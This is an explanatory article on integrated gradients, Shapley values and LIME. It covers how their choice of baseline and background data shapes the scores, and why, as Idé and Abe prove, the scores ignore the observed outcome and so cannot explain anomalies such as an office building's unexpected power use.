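# Why Shapley values and integrated gradients can mislead when diagnosing anomalies

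## What integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME compute

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular case by giving each input variable an attribution score, a number that expresses how much the variable contributed to that output. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and LIME are among the best known. Their original purpose was to explain predictions, but engineers and researchers have since used them to explain anomalies. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) lists applications of the Shapley value to faulty sensors, surprising crop yields and unusual warranty claims. Whether the methods suit this purpose is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on what exactly they compute.

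### An office building in October

Idé and Abe of IBM Research describe an office building in India. A commercial tool predicted the building's total power use every hour from 12 inputs about the weather (temperature, humidity) and time (hour of day, day of week, month). The researchers could query the tool but could not see its formula or the data behind it. In one month of test data, the meter readings differed sharply from the predictions on 2 October and again from 18 to 20 October.

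Someone looking at the readings for Thursday 19 October could ask three different things.

- Why did the model predict this value? The answer concerns the model alone. It might run: a weekday, office hours, warm weather, so a normal working load. The meter reading plays no part in it.
- Why does the observation differ from the prediction? This is about the gap between the two numbers. Idé and Abe call the task anomaly attribution: computing, for each input variable, the extent to which it is responsible for the observation being anomalous.
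- Which part of the system failed? Here an engineer wants the faulty variable, meaning the one whose sensor or mechanism actually broke.

Like 2 October, 19 October was a national holiday, and many workers were off. The tool lacked full calendar information, and Idé and Abe concluded that this limitation, not faulty equipment, most likely caused the anomaly. Correctly explaining why the tool predicted a normal Thursday would not have helped the building's managers understand the meter reading. Since "public holiday" was not among the 12 inputs, no method that spreads scores over those inputs could have identified it directly. At best, a high score on a related variable, such as the day of the week, could have hinted at it.

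### Prediction, deviation and anomaly score

Write x for the vector of inputs and y for the measured outcome. The observed pair (x, y) is the test point. A model that has learned from normal operation supplies the prediction f(x), the outcome one would expect if nothing were wrong. The deviation is r = y − f(x), the observed outcome minus the prediction, so a positive r means that the building used more power than expected. (Idé and Abe use the opposite sign.)

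An anomaly score rises as an observation becomes less likely under normal behaviour. The standard choice is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability density of the outcome y given the inputs x. The minus sign makes unlikely outcomes score high. If the deviation r follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the score equals r²/(2σ²) plus a term that does not depend on r. With σ at 10 kilowatts, a deviation of 10 kilowatts adds 0.5 to the score and a deviation of 30 adds 4.5. The bell curve was a fair assumption for the office building because the deviations had a single peak, even though power use itself had one peak for night and another for day.

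All of this applies to regression, where a measured outcome y can be compared with the prediction. Many anomaly detectors are unsupervised. They have no y and score only how unusual x is, for instance by −ln p(x). The two approaches can give different results for the same hour. A record heatwave makes x unusual, but if power use climbs as the model predicts, r stays near zero and the regression model does not flag the hour. The reverse happened in the building data. When Idé and Abe checked how far each input lay from its own average, they picked up swings in the weather but could not account for the October anomalies.

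The setting also determines which output an attribution method divides among the inputs. An unsupervised detector outputs an anomaly score, so dividing that score among the inputs is a way of explaining the anomaly. With a regression model, the method divides a prediction instead, which explains why the model made that prediction. Explaining the deviation requires a further argument.

### Integrated gradients

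Attribution requires something to compare the input with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from the idea that people blame a cause for an outcome by imagining the outcome without that cause. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), represents the cause's absence with a reference input called the baseline, and they suggest a black image for image recognition. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) keeps this convention and describes the baseline as an uninformative input that the model scores near zero. An office building has no obvious equivalent of the black image, and the attributions can change a good deal with the choice of baseline.

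The gradient at the test point, which measures how fast the prediction changes per unit of each variable, is simpler but can be zero even for a variable that produced the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, although it alone moved the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when heat has driven a cooling plant to full power, one more degree doesn't increase its load.

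IG therefore averages the slope over the whole way from the baseline x′ to the test point:

IGᵢ(x | x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The subscript i denotes one input variable, and the number α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position on the straight line from x′ to x. At each point on the line, ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the prediction with respect to variable i, and the integral averages these slopes. Multiplying this average by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the variable's change from x′ to x, gives the score. In the flat-topped example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. The variable changes by 2, so its score is 1, which equals the full change in the output.

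In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The prediction must vary continuously with the inputs, which excludes models built from decision trees. Their predictions jump in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the integral misses the jumps. Idé and Abe avoid this problem by estimating slopes from small finite changes in the inputs.

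Where no single baseline recommends itself, one can average over many. This gives expected integrated gradients (EIG):

EIGᵢ(x) = ∫ P(x′) IGᵢ(x | x′) dx′

This quantity is the average of the IG scores from every possible baseline x′, weighted by the probability P(x′) of each baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) covers the same quantity under the name distributional IG. Computing it requires P, or at least a sample of past data to approximate P. Idé and Abe had no such data for the office building.

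### Shapley values and the value function

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. What one employee adds depends on who is already there. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging the addition over all orders in which the employees could arrive:

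φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of player i, M is the number of players, and S runs over every group that does not include i, with |S| as its size. The function v gives the profit that a group makes, so the second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the fraction of all M! arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two players, φᵢ is the average of what i adds when arriving first and what i adds when arriving second. With 12 inputs there are 4,096 groups to evaluate, and each further input doubles that number, so software usually relies on sampling or other shortcuts.

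To apply Shapley values to a model, we treat the input variables as the players. But a model that takes 12 numbers cannot run on only five of them, so we need a rule for what it outputs when only the variables in a set S count as present. This rule is the value function v(S). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that different rules lead to very different scores. The three rules in common use all keep the present variables at their values from the test point, but they fill in the rest differently.

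- With a fixed baseline, the absent variables take their values from one reference input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- With the marginal distribution, v(S) is the average of f(x_S, x′_rest) over many inputs x′ from the data, chosen without regard to the values of the present variables.
- With the conditional distribution, v(S) = E[f(x′) | x′_S = x_S], the average prediction over those cases that share the present values with the test point.

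Suppose the hour, 3 p.m., counts as present and the temperature does not. A fixed baseline might replace the temperature with 20 degrees. The marginal rule replaces it with temperatures from the whole record, including cold nights, so it evaluates the model on afternoons that never occur. The conditional rule uses only temperatures from other afternoons. Chen and colleagues note that marginal Shapley values equal fixed-baseline Shapley values averaged over baselines from the data, which makes the marginal values the natural counterpart of EIG.

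Researchers disagree about whether the marginal or the conditional rule is right. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP software, defined their scores with the conditional rule but approximated it with the marginal rule by assuming independent inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule is correct and the conditional definition is mistaken. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), however, cites work arguing that marginal scores can mislead when inputs are highly correlated.

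In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model takes two inputs, p and q, and outputs q². In the data, (p, q) is (1, 1) or (1, 2) equally often, and very rarely (5, 5). At the test point (5, 5) the prediction is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Because p = 5 implies q = 5, the conditional rule splits the difference of 22.5 equally between the two inputs and gives 11.25 to p, which the model never uses. This looks wrong as an explanation of why the model predicted 25, and here Janzing and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. It might be less troubling to someone who cares about the physical system, since p does carry information about what happened.

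Richman and Wüthrich (2023) report in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* that, outside tree-based models, people usually choose the marginal rule because it is easier to compute. A method's name does not always show which rule it uses. Idé and Abe call their version the conditional expectation Shapley value, but their formulas average the absent variables over the marginal distribution.

### LIME

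Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another route. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), replaces a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it near the test point. The software generates a set of artificial inputs around x, obtains the model's prediction for each, gives more weight to those close to x, and fits a simple model g to the results. Formally, it looks for the g that minimises

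Σ over z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the artificial inputs, f(z) is the prediction of the original model and g(z) that of the simple one. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from x, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity, which keeps the explanation short. When g is linear, g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_M z_M, the slopes β₁ to β_M are the attribution scores.

The meaning of these slopes depends on how LIME is implemented. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses a plain version for continuous inputs, which scatters the artificial points in a bell-shaped cloud around x and fits a linear regression without a penalty. The paper proves that, with enough points, the slopes equal the gradient of f averaged over the cloud, so this version of LIME measures local sensitivity.

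By default, the LIME package instead cuts the range of each variable in a table of numbers into four bins, at the quartiles. It then fits g to yes-or-no features that record, for each variable, whether an artificial point falls in the same bin as x. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that if the original model is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the true slope, but the factor depends on the bins and can be zero. With evenly spread data and a test point near the middle, going from four bins to five pushed all the coefficients close to zero without any change to the model. Two test points in the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Idé and Abe use the version without bins.

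### What the scores add up to

IG and Shapley scores each obey a sum rule that fixes what they add up to. The rule is called completeness for IG and efficiency for Shapley values.

| Method | Point of comparison | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| IG | one baseline x′ | f(x) − f(x′) |
| Shapley, fixed baseline | one baseline x′ | f(x) − f(x′) |
| EIG | a distribution of baselines | f(x) − mean prediction |
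| Shapley, marginal or conditional | the data distribution | f(x) − mean prediction |
| LIME | the close vicinity of x | no fixed total |

If the tool predicts 300 kilowatts for some hour and its average prediction is 200, the 12 marginal Shapley scores for that hour add up to 100. None of these totals includes the outcome y, which is the starting point of Idé and Abe's objection to using the methods on anomalies.

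The methods can be compared on the model f = 2a + b, with test point a = 1, b = 4 and baseline (0, 0). The prediction is 6 at the test point and 0 at the baseline.

For IG, the slopes are 2 for a and 1 for b everywhere on the line, so their averages are also 2 and 1. Variable a has moved by 1 and scores 1 × 2 = 2. Variable b has moved by 4 and scores 4 × 1 = 4. For the Shapley value, the model outputs 0 with neither variable present, 2 with only a, 4 with only b, and 6 with both. Adding a raises the output by 2 and adding b raises it by 4, regardless of the order. Both methods return (2, 4), which adds up to 6 as the sum rule requires. Marginal Shapley values are the same if a and b average zero in the data, because for a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the slope times the distance from the mean.

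LIME without bins returns the slopes themselves, (2, 1). It ranks a above b, while IG and the Shapley value rank b above a. Both rankings are correct because they are based on different quantities. A score of 4 for b means b accounts for 4 of the 6 units between baseline and prediction, while a slope of 2 for a means one more unit of a would raise the prediction by 2. In the building, IG and Shapley scores would be in kilowatts, while a LIME slope for temperature would be in kilowatts per degree.

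IG and the Shapley value can also differ when variables interact. Idé and Abe proved that EIG and the marginal Shapley value agree up to the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion, so simple products of two variables cause no disagreement, but less regular functions can. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and test point (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. The first variable is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the test point, so IG attributes the whole increase to it. In the Shapley calculation, changing either variable alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

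## How the choice of baseline changes the scores

IG and the Shapley value often agree when they use the same baseline. Changing the baseline can change the scores much more than changing the method. It can move all the credit from one variable to another while the prediction stays the same.

### One prediction, four baselines

Let a be the number of electric heaters switched on in a room and b the power that each one draws, in kilowatts. The model f = a × b predicts the total load. With two heaters at 3 kilowatts each, the test point is (2, 3) and the prediction is 6. Four baselines give these scores:

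| Baseline (a, b) | Prediction at the baseline | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first three baselines all have a prediction of 0, so the sum rule fixes the total at 6 each time, but not how it is split between a and b. At (2, 0), both heaters are on but set to 0 kilowatts. Only b differs from the test point, so b gets all the credit. At (0, 3), the heaters are set to 3 kilowatts but switched off, so a gets all the credit. All three baselines are fair descriptions of "no load", but depending on which one an analyst picks, the number of heaters explains all, half or none of the load.

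In the last row, a rises by 1 between (1, 1) and (2, 3). The prediction's slope with respect to a equals b, which goes from 1 to 3 and averages 2, so a's IG score is 2. Changing a first raises the prediction by 1, from 1 to 2, and changing it after b raises the prediction by 3, from 3 to 6. The Shapley value is the average of these two increases, which is also 2.

The two methods give the same scores in all four rows, as expected for a simple product of two variables. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that they also match for longer products of distinct variables and for any sum of smooth functions of one variable each. The scores can differ when a product contains a power. For f = ab² at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the paper's formulas give IG scores of (6, 12) and Shapley scores of (9, 9). Shapley changes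 each variable in one jump, so a and b² split the total of 18 equally. IG moves both variables together in small steps. Since ab² is a × b × b, b counts twice and gets two thirds of the total.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if we cut each variable's change into many small changes and treat each one as a separate player, the Shapley values approach the IG scores as the small changes shrink. They also compare the methods on (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0). IG gives 180 and 36, the same 5-to-1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

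These differences are small compared with the effect of the baseline. For ab², switching from IG to the Shapley value at baseline (0, 0) changes the score of a from 6 to 9. Switching the baseline from (2, 0) to (0, 3) changes that score from 0 to 18 under either method. Feng and colleagues also trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated cases and compared the methods at 100 points, always with the same baseline. They judged the differences small enough that analysts could choose between the methods based on convenience.

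### Why the scores move

A variable with the same value in the baseline and the test point always scores zero. In IG its change is zero, and in the fixed-baseline Shapley value, replacing a number with an identical one doesn't change the model's output. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels score zero even when they form the object that the model recognised. Chen and colleagues point out that using an average image instead biases the scores against regions that resemble the average.

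For the same reason, scores depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues take a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and set every baseline value to zero. If men are coded as 0, a man's gender scores 0. If men are coded as 1 and the model's coefficients are adjusted to keep its predictions the same, the same man's gender scores −10. The score changes because the all-zero baseline represents a man in the first version and a woman in the second.

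The zero score can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant might want an explanation limited to things the applicant can change. Setting the baseline's age to the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero, so the explanation covers only the other variables.

A mean baseline solves the coding problem in the linear example, but the mean may be a state that never occurs. The average of a gender variable, for example, falls between the values for man and woman. The mean can also be a state that occurs but isn't typical. In the office building, the mean hour over full days is 11.5, shortly before noon. An office probably draws much more power than average then, so the baseline would represent a busy time of day.

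The variables in a physical system constrain each other, which makes a baseline harder to choose. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that the mean state of a system with many variables is often a state the system never reaches. Even when both endpoints are real states, the straight line between them can pass through physically meaningless states. The IG scores then include slopes from parts of the line where the model had no training data.

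### Marginal against conditional averaging

Averaging over many rows of data, instead of picking one baseline, brings back the choice between the marginal and the conditional rule.

The impossible cases that the marginal rule creates can change which variable scores highest. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, give the example of a 35-year-old whose loan application is rejected. The data include both the applicant's age and a life stage (young, middle or older) that follows directly from age. When the standard SHAP calculation keeps the age of 35 and takes everything else from a 63-year-old, it evaluates the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Life stage scored highest in this calculation, at 0.2299. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations consistent with the data, the score of life stage fell to exactly 0 and age ranked first. They computed both sets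 of scores exactly, over all background rows and all groups of variables, so sampling error cannot explain the change.

A score of 0 isn't necessarily correct for every purpose. Marginal Shapley values always give zero to a variable that has no effect on the model's output, so the score of 0.2299 shows that the life-stage label affects this model's output in at least some of the combinations tested. A developer looking for bugs would want to know that, but it is of little use to the applicant, who cannot be 35 and "older" at once.

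The conditional rule can credit unused variables in real data as well as in constructed examples like the one with p and q. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available variables, yet conditional Shapley values also credited the other seven. Chen and colleagues cite a model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index. Conditional scores still ranked body mass index as highly important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

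Estimating the conditional averages is also hard. If every value in the test point is unique in the data, as a temperature of 27.38 degrees might be, fixing any one variable leaves only the test point to average over. The first variable in each order is then credited with the whole difference between the model's output for that point and its average output. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every variable the same score, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Counting nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how close a value must be to count.

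Chen and colleagues accept marginal values for finding out which inputs the model's formula uses, and conditional values for finding out which inputs carry information about its output. That seems right, and it means an analyst has to decide on the purpose before computing anything.

### How large the effect is in practice

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured baseline sensitivity in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, using the image classifier ResNet18 and 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ran each method with three baselines: a black image, an average-colour image and a blurred copy of the input. They rated the results with DiffID, which tracks the classifier's confidence as pixels are added or removed in order of their attribution scores. A higher value means that the pixels with high scores have a larger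 effect on the classifier's confidence.

| Method | Black | Mean | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Guided IG and spectral IG replace plain IG's straight-line path with other paths. Changing only the baseline, from black to blurred, nearly doubles plain IG's score. It also cuts spectral IG's lead over plain IG from 0.189 to 0.010 and puts plain IG ahead of guided IG. Kim and colleagues followed common practice in using a black baseline for plain IG in their main comparison, so much of the advantage they report there may come from a poor baseline for IG. However, the test covers only one classifier, and DiffID itself involves a choice much like that of a baseline, because removing a pixel means putting something in its place.

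Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 model, a classic chaotic system whose three variables follow three short, fully known equations. They trained a neural network to forecast the system's state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly, and applied seven attribution methods to the network at 500 states. They also calculated reference scores directly from the equations, using a separate formula for each type of method. The methods fell into three groups: plain slopes, which need no baseline; methods with a built-in reference, such as slope times input value; and methods with a baseline chosen by the user, including IG and Shapley values.

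For the two groups of methods that use some kind of reference, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the formula made for their own group, excluding one variant that behaved differently. The correlation with the formula made for the other group was only 0.19 to 0.33. The signs of the scores agreed much better, in 65 to 76 per cent of cases even across groups. Two methods can therefore agree fairly well on whether a variable pushes the forecast up or down but differ greatly on how much. The drop in correlation cannot be attributed to the baseline alone, because the groups also differ in how they use slopes, and IG used the mean state as its baseline throughout.

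In a 2023 climate study that Higgs and colleagues review, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures, then explained its prediction for 2022 using three different baselines. With a baseline of zero, the scores highlighted the tropics and subtropics, where solar heating is strong. With the average for 1850–1880, they highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans, which have warmed since then. With the year 2025, which was 0.3 °C warmer in their data, the scores were small everywhere. Each map reasonably answers a different question: why 2022 was at about 15 °C and not at 0 °C, why it was warmer than the pre-industrial climate, and why it was cooler than 2025.

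In the same study, IG and a Shapley-based method gave almost identical results whenever they shared a baseline. Results were less consistent in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026), which applied five methods to a network that detects depression from brain recordings of 140 people. The gradient-based methods and those that disturb the input agreed substantially, but DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, produced a distinct pattern. Either its reference data or the approximation could explain the difference.

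### What the remedies achieve

Chen and colleagues recommend averaging scores over a distribution of baselines because the choice of a single baseline is often arbitrary. In the heater example, suppose that (2, 0) and (0, 3) are equally likely baselines. The average scores are (3, 3), which looks balanced, although one baseline gives *a* no credit and the other gives it all the credit. Reporting the spread along with the average would reveal this disagreement.

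Averaging over a broad population also makes the explanation less local. For 3 p.m. on a working day, a sample from the building's whole record includes many nights, so the hour of the day gets a large score because afternoons are busier than nights. That is true of every afternoon, so the score explains little about this one. If the sample contains only weekday afternoons, the hour scores close to zero, and the other scores show how this afternoon differs from comparable ones. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where comparing an older man's mortality risk with that of other older men answers a different question from comparing it with everyone's.

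But a narrower sample leaves fewer rows, which increases sampling error. In the heater example, the score of a is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3. An average over 25 random baselines has a standard error of 0.6, and over 100 baselines it is still 0.3, a tenth of the average score. Halving the error takes four times as many baselines, and IG needs a separate path calculation for each one. At 50 gradient evaluations per path, 100 baselines require 5,000 evaluations per test point.

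Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, propose a faster way to average over baselines, taking them only from the line between an initial baseline and the test point. The average then reduces to a single IG calculation that gives more weight to slopes near the test point, so it takes no more computation than ordinary IG. If the slopes contain random noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third of that under ordinary IG, which they confirmed in simulations with three simple functions.

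The gain is smaller than it sounds because the scores also shrink. For a linear model, every score falls to half its former size, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 per cent, so the noise grows by about 15 per cent relative to the scores. For curved functions, the relative noise can fall. With f = x² and baseline 0, the score falls to two thirds, so the relative noise drops by about 13 per cent. The scores also now add up to f(x) minus the average prediction along the line, instead of f(x) − f(x′). The initial baseline still matters. In the heater example, this method gives scores of (2, 2) from baseline (0, 0) but (0, 3) from (2, 0).

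Spectral IG, which changes the path from baseline to image, was the method least sensitive to the choice of baseline in the ImageNet test. It breaks the difference between image and baseline into components and adds the largest first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. This order suits photographs. When Kim and colleagues tried spectral IG on language models that classify short texts, with the baseline held fixed, plain IG did better in three of four tests at spectral IG's usual setting.

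Changing the path also doesn't change the endpoints. In the heater example, a is 2 at both endpoints, (2, 0) and (2, 3), so it scores zero on any path along which each variable moves only towards its final value. A better path can reduce noise from erratic slopes, but it doesn't show whether (2, 0) was the right baseline.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the input baseline with a reference prediction. The method starts from the test point and changes it step by step towards a point where the model gives every class the same probability. The rationale is that "no information" is easier to define for a prediction than for an image. On six image classifiers, the method clearly improved one quality measure and was competitive on others. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the reference is still a choice and suggest alternatives, such as a tie between two selected classes.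 The method also needs class probabilities, which a tool that predicts kilowatts doesn't produce.

Martino and Tschiatschek review methods that weight candidate baselines by suitability or use domain knowledge to choose them. In particle physics, for instance, averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful scores than a baseline of zero. Higgs and colleagues recommend deriving the baseline from the scientific question and reporting it with every set of scores. This seems the most promising remedy because it treats the baseline as part of the question. It works best when the question includes a specific comparison, such as with the pre-industrial climate or a faulty machine's normal operation. Otherwise, several baselines may be equally defensible, and it is sensible to show the results for more than one.

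### Background data as a source of error and manipulation

SHAP software takes its baselines from a background dataset that the user supplies. Two analysts who each draw a large random sample from the same training data will get nearly the same scores. Chen and colleagues explain that randomly drawn rows give an unbiased estimate of the marginal average. With a small sample, clustering the data first helps to cover its full range.

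This argument covers sampling from a given population, not the choice of the population. The baselines must also match the population in how the variables occur together. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = x₁ × x₂ at the test point (1, 1), with data in which (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. The Shapley scores, averaged over these baselines, are 0.25 each. If the columns are shuffled independently so that all four combinations of 0 and 1 become equally common, each variable keeps the same distribution, but the scores rise to 0.375 each.

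A skewed background can distort the scores far more. In the heater example, if 90 per cent of the background rows are (2, 0) and 10 per cent are (0, 3), the average scores are 0.6 for a and 5.4 for b. With the proportions reversed, they are 5.4 for a and 0.6 for b. In both cases, the average prediction over the background is 0 and the scores add up to 6, so checking these figures would not reveal the skew.

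Anyone who controls the background data can exploit this. A lender could hide a linear model's reliance on age by supplying background rows for people of about the applicant's age. The applicant's age would then be close to the background mean, so the score for age would be close to zero, however steep the slope. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend almost the same calculation for loan applicants, with a baseline that deliberately shares the applicant's age, but their applicant knows about the choice. An auditor would therefore need to see the background rows or, better, choose them before anyone computes the scores.

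## The case that these methods cannot see a deviation

A better baseline changes what the prediction is compared with, but it does not bring the measured outcome y into the calculation. To include y, *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) applied modified versions of LIME and the Shapley value, called LIME+ and SV+, to the deviation instead of the prediction. One test used a function of two inputs shaped like a Mexican hat, at a point where it predicts about 0.1. Each method returned the same scores for an observed outcome of 0.2, above the prediction, as for an outcome of 0, below it. LIME+, for example, gave the first input −0.29 both times.

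Idé and colleagues wrote that one could prove this insensitivity mathematically, but they did not include a proof. Idé and Abe (2023) proved it for each method in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* and concluded that IG, EIG, the Shapley value and LIME are all unsuitable for explaining anomalies.

### The definition

Let Aᵢ(x, y) be the score that a method gives to input i at the test point (x, y). Idé and Abe call the method deviation-agnostic if

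Aᵢ(x, y) = Aᵢ(x, y + Δ)

for every model f, every test point, every input i and every number Δ. In other words, moving the observed outcome up or down while the inputs stay the same never changes a score.

Suppose the tool for the office building predicts 300 kilowatts for some hour. A deviation-agnostic method gives each input, such as the temperature, the same score whether the meter shows 300 kilowatts (a normal hour), 400 (waste) or 200 (half the equipment has shut down).

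This is trivial for a method that explains only f(x), because f(x) does not depend on y. The theorems matter because they also cover the methods when applied to F(x, y) = f(x) − y. F is the deviation r with its sign reversed, so using r instead would only flip the sign of every score.

### How y disappears

Readers can follow each proof using the model f = 2a + b from the comparison of methods above. At the test point a = 1, b = 4, the prediction is 6. Suppose the observed outcome is either 6, which is normal, or 10, which deviates from the prediction by 4.

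**Integrated gradients.** The scores depend on the slopes along the path, which now runs from a baseline (x′, y′) to the test point (x, y) because F depends on y as well. But y is a separate term in F and does not contain xᵢ, so

∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

at every point on the path. In the example the slopes are 2 and 1 whatever the meter shows, and with baseline (0, 0) the scores are (2, 4) for both outcomes.

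EIG averages these IG scores over many baselines, each with its own outcome y′. The IG score does not depend on y′ either, so averaging over y′ has no effect, and the result is the ordinary EIG of the prediction.

**Shapley values.** The value function v(S) is now the average of f(x_S, x′_rest) − y, where y keeps its observed value whichever inputs count as present. The contribution of input i to a group S is

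v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = [average of f with i present − y] − [average of f with i absent − y]

and y cancels. In the example with y = 10 and baseline (0, 0), the value function is −10 with neither input, −8 with only a, −6 with only b and −4 with both. Adding a still raises it by 2 and adding b still raises it by 4.

**LIME.** The method now subtracts the same y from the prediction at each of about 1,000 artificial points z, then fits its linear model as before. It chooses the intercept β₀ and the slopes β to minimise

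average of [f(z) − y − β₀ − β·z]² + ν × Σ|βᵢ|

where ν sets the strength of a penalty that pushes small slopes to zero. The outcome y and the intercept β₀ appear only as the sum y + β₀, and the penalty does not apply to the intercept. If some intercept and slopes fit f best, then lowering the intercept by y fits f − y equally well with the same slopes. In the example, LIME fits 2a + b − 10 instead of 2a + b. The intercept moves from 0 to −10, but LIME does not report the intercept as a score.

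Idé and Abe add that the slopes are unique because the function to be minimised is convex. Convexity alone does not guarantee this, since a convex function can have a flat bottom with many minimisers, but with 1,000 scattered points and a dozen inputs, the best slopes are unique in practice.

All these proofs work because the methods vary the inputs and hold y constant, and a constant has no effect on slopes or differences. The result also follows from two axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi list among the desirable properties of an attribution method. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two functions to equal the sum of their separate scores. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any variable that the function does not depend on. F is the sum of f and the constant −y, which does not depend on any input, so the constant's scores are all zero. Any method that satisfies both axioms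 therefore gives F the same scores as f. This makes the problem hard to fix within these methods, because people often choose Shapley values and IG for satisfying such axioms.

Under the sum rule, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. With y = 10, the scores (2, 4) add up to 6, although F equals −4 at the test point. Idé's lecture slides, *Explaining Anomalies of Black-Box Regression Function*, show the slope, the rise from a reference point and the deviation on one graph of a model's curve. The deviation is the vertical gap between the curve and the observation, and no method in the group measures it.

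In the office building, LIME was the only one of these methods that Idé and Abe could run without a baseline or past data. Its scores showed a regular weekly pattern and little else, even around the October anomalies. Idé and Abe also count it as evidence for the theorem that the pattern barely changed when they varied ν. This is weak evidence, because changing ν does not change y. The lack of any response on the anomalous days supports the theorem better.

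### The integrated gradient family

Idé and Abe suspected that methods with the same blind spot might share a mathematical structure. They use two theorems to group all four methods into what they call the integrated gradient family.

The first is the agreement between EIG and the marginal Shapley value up to second order. Write Δᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ for an input's distance from the baseline, and let angle brackets stand for an average over baselines. Then Idé and Abe show that both scores are approximately

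⟨Δᵢ⟩ × ∂f/∂xᵢ − ½ × Σₖ ⟨ΔᵢΔₖ⟩ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xₖ

with all derivatives taken at the test point. The first term is the slope times the average distance. The second corrects for the change in the slope between baseline and test point, including changes caused by other inputs.

The factor ½ arises differently in the two methods. In EIG, the correction is largest at the baseline and falls steadily to zero at the test point, so it averages half its full size along the path. In the Shapley value, the interaction between inputs i and k counts towards i only if k is still absent when i joins, which happens in half of all orders.

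The other theorem connects IG to LIME through a derivative. In the heater example, where f = ab, the IG score of a is (a − a′)(b + b′)/2, and its derivative with respect to a is (b + b′)/2. At the test point (2, 3), this derivative is 1.5 from baseline (0, 0) and 2.95 from baseline (1.9, 2.9). As the baseline approaches the test point, the derivative approaches 3, which is the slope of f with respect to a and therefore LIME's score. The IG score itself shrinks to zero because a − a′ does.

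Grouping the methods into a family gives a common description of their scores: they measure how far the prediction moves from some reference point, or how fast it moves. Each method has its own short proof that it is deviation-agnostic, so the proofs do not depend on the grouping. The link to LIME is fairly loose, because it relates LIME to the derivative of IG, not to IG itself.

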